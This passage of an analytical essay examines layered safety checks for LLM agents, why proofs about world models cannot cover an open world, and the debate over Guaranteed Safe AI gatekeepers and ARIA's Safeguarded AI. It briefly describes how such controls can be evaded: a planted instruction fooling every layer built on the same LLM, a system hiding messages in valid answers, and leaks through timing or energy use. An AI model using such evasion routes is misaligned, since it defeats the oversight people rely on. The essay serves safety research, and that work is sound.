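| Illustrative figures by Bensalem and colleagues | 82.6% | 0.4% |
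| As much as possible | 90.0% | 5% |

If each layer guards against a different hazard, one failure is enough for harm, and failures that coincide reduce the number of bad runs. If the layers are back-ups against the same hazard, harm requires all three to fail, and failures that coincide can raise the risk from 0.04% to 5%, a factor of 125. Bensalem and colleagues say in one place that shared failures make the bounds too pessimistic and in another that they increase the true risk. With fixed failure rates, the first claim holds for layers that must all work, and the second holds for back-ups. One of their formulas also gives a lower bound of 83.0%, which is above the exact value of 82.6%, because it adds back the overlap between pairs of failures without subtracting the overlap of all three.

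For the file agent, suppose three checks each have to confirm that a backup exists before a deletion. When the backup catalogue is correct, each check misses a missing backup 5% of the time, independently of the others. All three then miss it in $0.05^3$ of cases, or 1 in 8,000. But all three read the same catalogue, and in 2% of cases it wrongly lists the missing backup as present. The chance that every check passes is therefore

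$$0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.05^3 \approx 2.0\%$$

Measured separately, each check would show a failure rate of 6.9%. Multiplying the three rates gives a 0.03% chance that all three fail together, about one sixtieth of the true figure. Adding a fourth check that reads the same catalogue could not bring the risk below 2%. Replacing one of the three with a check that opens the backup itself would lower the risk to about 0.11%, even if the new check also misses 5% of missing backups.

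Layers that use the same LLM can fail together, for example when a planted instruction misleads all of them. Bensalem and colleagues suggest basing the functional layer on a model of physical motion that shares nothing with the LLM. They also suggest using different LLMs in different layers, but those layers would be less independent, since the models were trained on much of the same data and all process the same plan.

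Independent readings and additional layers don't help if every layer uses the same incomplete labels. If the plan check, the shield and the read-back program all treat deletions inside the permitted folder as harmless, all three will pass the deletion of a payroll file there.

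## Whether a proof about a model can ever cover the world

Ruling out harms that every layer of checking misses requires showing that the checks rely on a complete description of the world. Computer scientists have argued since at least the 1980s that no proof can show this for an open environment. The argument is sound, but it establishes less than it may seem to. It is also central to a dispute about Guaranteed Safe AI, a proposal to let powerful AI systems take only actions that pass a check against a model of the world.

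### Missiles, the moon and a specification

On 5 October 1960, the American missile-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported many Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The station's radar had picked up its own signals reflected off the rising moon. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) recounts that the people assessing the alarm dismissed it because the system was new, international tension was fairly low and the Soviet leader was in New York.

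Smith argues that a proof of the system's correctness would not have prevented the alarm. Such a proof compares a formal specification, which describes acceptable behaviour, with a program, which lists the steps that should produce it. Both use the terms of a model that defines what kinds of things exist and how they behave. If the model contains missiles and aircraft but no moon, neither the specification nor the program mentions the moon, and the proof can still succeed.

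A mathematical proof can show that a program and its specification agree under a model. According to Smith, there is no theory of the relationship between the model and the world, although systems commonly fail there. He therefore wants computer scientists to call the result of such a proof "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

A program can be consistent with its specification without doing what its designer wanted. Suppose a program must split a number $C$ into factors, and the specification requires numbers $A$ and $B$ with $A \times B = C$. A program that always returns 1 and $C$ satisfies it, so for 14 the answer is 1 and 14. If the designer then forbids 1, the program may return −1 and −14, which still meets the specification.

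Ordinary objects have the same problem. In another of Smith's examples, a contract for a refrigerator specifies an internal temperature of 3 to 6 degrees, a maximum power and a price. The buyer also assumes that the refrigerator won't throw things across the room when someone opens the door, but no contract lists every such assumption. The contract also relies on sensible use, since running a toaster inside will push the temperature out of range.

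A simulation doesn't test the model against the world either, because engineers build the simulation from a model too. When the simulated shop in Sah and colleagues' tests accepted an invented customer, that showed only how the model of a shop behaves.

### Conditions that nobody listed

In 1977, John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, described a related difficulty called the qualification problem. Krentsel and colleagues summarise it as the difficulty of stating every condition under which an intended outcome should hold.

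A model might include the rule that deleting a file frees the space it occupied. On many systems, this is false if another program still has the file open, a second name refers to the same data, or the system keeps a snapshot of the old contents. A designer can add these three exceptions to the model, but that doesn't show whether there are others.

Krentsel and colleagues combine the two difficulties in one argument. Let $P$ be the program, $R$ the written requirements, $M$ the model of the environment, $W$ the real world and $I$ what the people concerned want. The requirement gap lies between $R$ and $I$, and the model gap between $M$ and $W$. For the model gap, their argument has four steps:

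1. A proof establishes that $P$ satisfies $R$ in every execution that $M$ allows.
2. Whether $M$ includes every condition in $W$ that could affect the outcome is a question about $W$ as well as $M$. Reasoning inside $M$ cannot answer it.
3. Adding detail gives a larger model, and the same question then arises for that model. Even a formal description of the whole of $W$ would be another model.
4. Testing $P$ directly in $W$ covers only the conditions that occur during the tests. Many others are too rare, costly or dangerous to try, and $W$ keeps changing.

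Adding a premise such as "these are all the programs that read the folder" would let the proof cover every program on the list. It would not avoid the second step, because the premise is a claim about the world that someone has to establish by looking.

Showing that there is no requirement gap, meaning that $R$ matches $I$, would require the verdict of the people concerned on every possible outcome. People often can't state a rule until they see a case that breaks it. For example, a manager may realise that large refunds need human approval only after an agent has paid its first four-figure refund. A program that predicts people's verdicts would not solve this, because it could match every recorded verdict and still be wrong about the next case.

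Krentsel and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for cases in which the tests accept a program that violates $R$ in an execution allowed by $M$. They cite a study of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, in which 7.8% of the patches that counted as correct failed the developers' own tests. A sound proof completely closes this gap for a given $R$ and $M$, but it does not close the other two gaps. For example, a proof that a database survives a power cut may assume that a disk has stored data permanently once it reports having done so. If the disk reports too early, data can be lost in a power cut even though the proof is valid.

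### What the argument leaves open

The argument shows that, in an open and changing world, nobody can certify that a model has omitted nothing relevant. It doesn't show that the omissions are large or likely to cause harm, because the same four steps apply to a model that omits the moon and to one that omits only a harmless detail.

Evidence from real use can limit the risk from conditions that a proof's model omits. Suppose an agent completes 3,000 jobs on a live system and an independent audit finds no harm. If the jobs are independent and future ones resemble them, the rate of harm is below about 0.1% at 95% confidence. This limit covers every omitted condition, including those nobody has thought of, as long as the audit would have detected the harm.

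An operator can use evidence to estimate how incomplete a list of causes is without knowing which causes are missing. Suppose the operator has investigated 500 cases in which events deviated from the model, and 10 of them had a cause seen in no other case. The standard Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next deviation has a new cause is about 10/500, or 2%.

Both calculations assume that the mix of situations stays the same. A new tool, a new group of users or an agent that searches harder for loopholes can invalidate either one. They also work poorly for rare disasters, because establishing a very low limit takes millions of harmless jobs. Smith accepts that people mostly trust programs because the programs have worked for some time in their real setting. He was concerned with missile defence, where nobody could ever run that test.

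Nancy Leveson, in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, writes that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements. If so, proving that programs meet their requirements would have prevented few of those accidents. But she is describing what causes accidents, not how often systems with proofs fail.

The four steps are also not a reason to prefer testing to proof. A tester has to assume that test conditions resemble later use, and a human reviewer may overlook the same condition that the designer missed.

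### Where both gaps can close

Krentsel and colleagues make an exception for cases in which people can state exactly what they want and which conditions matter. Their example is an 8-bit adder, a circuit that receives two whole numbers from 0 to 255 and must output

$$(x+y) \bmod 256$$

There are only 65,536 pairs of inputs, and the rules of logic determine what an ideal circuit does with each. If the circuit only has to satisfy this equation, the requirement $R$ and the model $M$ can both be complete. The certificate then covers only the equation. Timing, power use, heat tolerance and behaviour after a fault would each require additions to $R$ and $M$, and each addition could have gaps.

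An adder that always meets its specification can still contribute to harm. For inputs of 200 and 100, the correct output of an 8-bit adder is 44, because its sums wrap around at 256. If a programmer used this circuit to keep an agent's running total of payments, the guardrail would count $300 of spending as $44 and let the agent continue.

Other domains come close to the adder in some respects:

| Domain | What narrows the gaps | What can still go wrong |
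|---|---|---|
| Checking a formal mathematical proof | The relevant world is the formal system itself | Someone translated the original conjecture into the wrong formula |
| Designing digital chips | Precise rules define inputs, states and outputs | Heat, manufacturing variation or information leaks through power use |
| Speeding up an existing program | The old program shows what the new one should do | Nobody compares the two on an unusual input, or the old program was wrong |
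| Testing in a simulator learned from data | The simulator reproduces many real conditions | The simulator itself is wrong about a condition that matters |

Smith draws a similar boundary around what the computer scientist Terry Winograd called "systematic domains", where the relevant objects and relationships are clear in advance. Warehouse inventories and the flight paths of airliners are fairly systematic, but negotiations and other situations that depend on human intentions are not. A phone company can model which lines are connected but not what the callers will talk about.

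A program can keep an exact inventory of the files in the shared folder, so a proof about that inventory can be complete. A proof about harm to colleagues isn't complete, because whether a colleague will need one of those files tomorrow depends on the colleague's plans.

### Guaranteed Safe AI and the missing moon

Dalrymple and colleagues proposed Guaranteed Safe AI in 2024. Under their scheme, a powerful AI system submits its outputs to a gatekeeper instead of acting directly. The gatekeeper has a world model that predicts what an output would lead to, a safety specification that defines which results are acceptable, and a verifier that proves either that the predicted results meet the specification or that the probability of violating it is below some limit.

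The definition of "guaranteed safe" requires certifying that the world model covers every relevant future effect. The four-step argument implies that nobody can do this in an open world. Most of the published criticism is a version of this point.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the proposal, quotes the critic Andrew Dickson, who argues that any proof will apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. He also doubts that anyone could collect enough data about the current state of the world to start the calculation. He gives the Perseverance Mars lander as an example of what proofs achieve today. Engineers had proved properties of its software, but not that it would land safely or that a transistor wouldn't fail.

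Defenders of formal methods replied partly by arguing that known physical laws appear to account for everything that happens at everyday energies, and that engineers have tested models of fluids, circuits and structures that are consistent with those laws. On this view, unknown laws need not leave gaps in a model of the physical world. In *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics* (2024), Steve Omohundro, a leading advocate of provably safe AI, attributes much of the scepticism to misunderstandings about how physics and experiments support engineering models.

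Critics replied that engineers seldom derive their working models from fundamental equations, because the full calculation is impossible in practice. Engineers instead fit the models to measurements and add safety margins.

A more basic difficulty for the physics argument is that complete laws don't fully describe any particular situation. The laws of physics are the same whether or not a payroll program reads a certain file, so the designer still has to find out whether it does. Physics also doesn't determine which outcomes count as harm. The argument is therefore much stronger for a circuit or a bridge than for an agent that works with people's files.

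### Whether moving the problem helps

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing library, says that a world model and a verifier don't solve the problem but have "just moved it around a bit", since someone must still show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather have researchers list the threats directly and explain why each one would or wouldn't occur.

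The objection about the world model applies to the proposal. He also objects that neural networks are far too large for formal analysis, but this doesn't apply because the verifier checks what the network submits, not the network itself.

But moving a problem can make it easier. Hatfield-Dodds says that building a DNA synthesis machine able to prove a sequence safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. In a comment under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Omohundro answers that he never proposed such a machine. In his proposal, a biosafety board would list permitted sequences, and the machine would provably refuse all others. The board would have to assess only the sequences on its list, not every sequence a customer might order. It could still approve a harmful sequence by mistake, but the machine would not make one that the board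 had never assessed.

The agent with 200 files could work the same way. A person would list the files the agent may delete, and the gatekeeper would block every other deletion. The person might still list a payroll file by mistake, but the agent couldn't delete a file through the gatekeeper if nobody had reviewed it. Drawing up the list would take time, and the gatekeeper would also block any useful deletion that wasn't on it.

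The defence itself suggests another method for biology, which is to show that a virus can't infect humans by checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells. The virus would pass if no pair could let it in. This test is deliberately cautious and would also reject some useful gene therapies. But it addresses only human infection, so a virus that destroyed wheat crops would pass even though it could cause a famine.

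### Wrong models that give true bounds

Jobst Heitzig raised the most general form of the worry in a reply to Omohundro. Proofs apply only to formal models, and all models are wrong to some extent, so it is unclear what a proof guarantees about the world.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers part of this well. A model can be wrong in its details and still support a true limit. For example, a prediction that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody can predict whether it will be 31 or 44. This is called over-approximation, and the abstract models of circuits use it too.

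Where probabilities are uncertain, the designer can use a set of models $\mathcal{M}$ instead of a single one and require

$$\sup_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Pr_m(\text{unsafe}) \le \varepsilon$$

The left side is the risk under the worst model in the set. Baheri and Wei take this worst case over their confidence sets. Heitzig also recommends a worst-case approach, because he doubts that ordinary probabilities suit human behaviour or unique large-scale events.

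The guarantee then holds only if the set includes a model that allows for the real behaviour. A larger set is more likely to include one, but it also raises the limit, possibly so far that the agent can't do anything useful.

The agent that deletes 20 of 200 files illustrates both effects. Three of the 200 are in use elsewhere, so the true chance of harm is 27% if the agent picks at random. If the designer knows only that at most four are in use, the upper bound on the risk is about 35%, which is higher than the true risk but still informative. With a 5% limit on risk, the agent may delete two files, but it could delete three if the designer knew the exact number in use.

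Suppose the designer also refuses to assume that the agent picks at random. In the worst case, the agent's first pick is a file in use, so the limit is 100% and the gatekeeper must forbid every deletion. The model is still sound but useless for this job. Caution about the probabilities also doesn't correct a false premise about the number of files. If the designer wrongly believes that at most two files are in use, the limit is about 19%, well below the true risk.

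A commenter on the defence, apparently Hatfield-Dodds, calls it "risible" to claim that sound models can be tight enough to be useful. This is too sweeping, since such models have long worked for circuits and some kinds of software. But the doubt seems reasonable for agents that deal with people, until somebody builds a convincing example.

### Short horizons and small channels

The defence also relies on monitoring with a safe fallback. In one version, the verifier checks only that the fallback could still recover after the powerful system's next two steps. The model then has to be accurate only over a short period, which is easier than predicting months ahead.

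The same comment calls monitoring an excellent idea but pointless for anyone who really believed in the guarantee. That criticism is fair if "guaranteed" refers to the proof alone, but monitoring still has a purpose under a conditional guarantee because it checks one of the conditions. Checks with short horizons also handle delayed harms poorly. If an agent deletes a file that isn't needed for payroll until weeks later, a check of the next two steps finds nothing unless the specification already treats the deletion as unsafe.

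Another proposal limits how much an AI system can communicate. A clever system might hide a harmful message in a solution that passes every check. If the verifier also proves that the solution is the only correct one, the system can only give that answer or decline, so it can convey at most one bit of information. This approach doesn't need a model of human psychology.

But the one-bit limit depends on a model of how information can get out. As another commenter points out, the system could also convey information through how long it takes to answer or how much energy it uses. The limit holds only if the designer has thought of those channels and closed them. The method also excludes most of what people use language models for, since a request to draft a letter, for example, has no unique correct answer.

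### Points that experiments could settle

In their defence of the approach, advocates say it suits domains with a solid scientific basis, such as electricity grids and supply chains. They don't recommend it for chatbots or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Many LLM agents handle requests, emails and customers, so much of their work falls outside the scope the advocates set. Hatfield-Dodds, if he wrote the comment, objects that advocates cite closed domains to show that the approach is feasible and powerful general AI to show that it is important.

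No experiment will prove that a model is complete, but several of the other disagreements are empirical. Researchers can measure whether a sound model of a particular system is tight enough to permit useful work, how often reality deviates from the model, and whether the fallback takes over in time. They can also test whether AI assistance makes such models less work to write without adding mistakes that human reviewers miss.

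The defence cites a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind. Its developers trained it in a simulator that used three extra springs to represent the soft rubber of the bat, and the robot played well enough to beat most human players. This shows that a crude model can support good performance, but not that it can support a safety guarantee. According to the defence, the approximation has no certified limit on its error.

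Stronger evidence comes from HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA. According to Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Resistance to intrusion is narrower than safe flight, but the result shows that a proof about software can provide protection outside the model.

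### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The largest test of these ideas may come from Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British research agency ARIA that Nora Ammann directs. Its original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees. Its organisers hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page said that success would depend on showing that the gatekeeper "actually works in a safety-critical domain".

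ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) announced that the programme would no longer invest in specialised AI systems, because general ones were improving faster than expected. The £18 million set aside for that work went to tools for writing models and checking proofs. In the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and will end in late 2027.

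These changes are weak evidence about whether the original idea works, because the reasons given for them are the pace of AI progress and the prospects for international agreement, not a failed trial. The move to cybersecurity fits the view that proofs work best where engineers can describe the system exactly. But Ammann also justifies it by the growing ability of AI systems to carry out attacks, so it isn't an admission that the approach can't work for physical systems. She still hopes to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices.

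The revised plan sets out goals and open questions but gives no measured rate of harm for an AI system behind a gatekeeper, so it does not settle the main empirical dispute. One goal is to express limits on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. That would address some problems with labelling single states as unsafe, though doing nothing can be a poor baseline.

The plan also incorporates much of the critics' view of where the difficulty lies. Ammann expects that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to examine carefully. She wants tools that help people find unusual cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. For scientific models, such as climate or epidemic models, she suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness, which is close to what Smith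 recommended in 1985.

A direct test would set the risk limit before the system starts work. An independent team would then record all harm, including harm outside the specification, and compare the rate of harm with the limit. The team would also record how much useful work the gatekeeper blocked, because a gatekeeper that blocks everything would otherwise pass.

Krentsel and colleagues propose a complementary test, in which researchers hide omissions in the requirements, change the environment and introduce faults into the checks. The developers and their agents would have to find these problems without being told where they are. Such a benchmark could compare methods fairly and would measure how well each one finds missing conditions before they cause damage. A good score would still be weaker evidence that a method can find omissions the benchmark's designers had not thought of.
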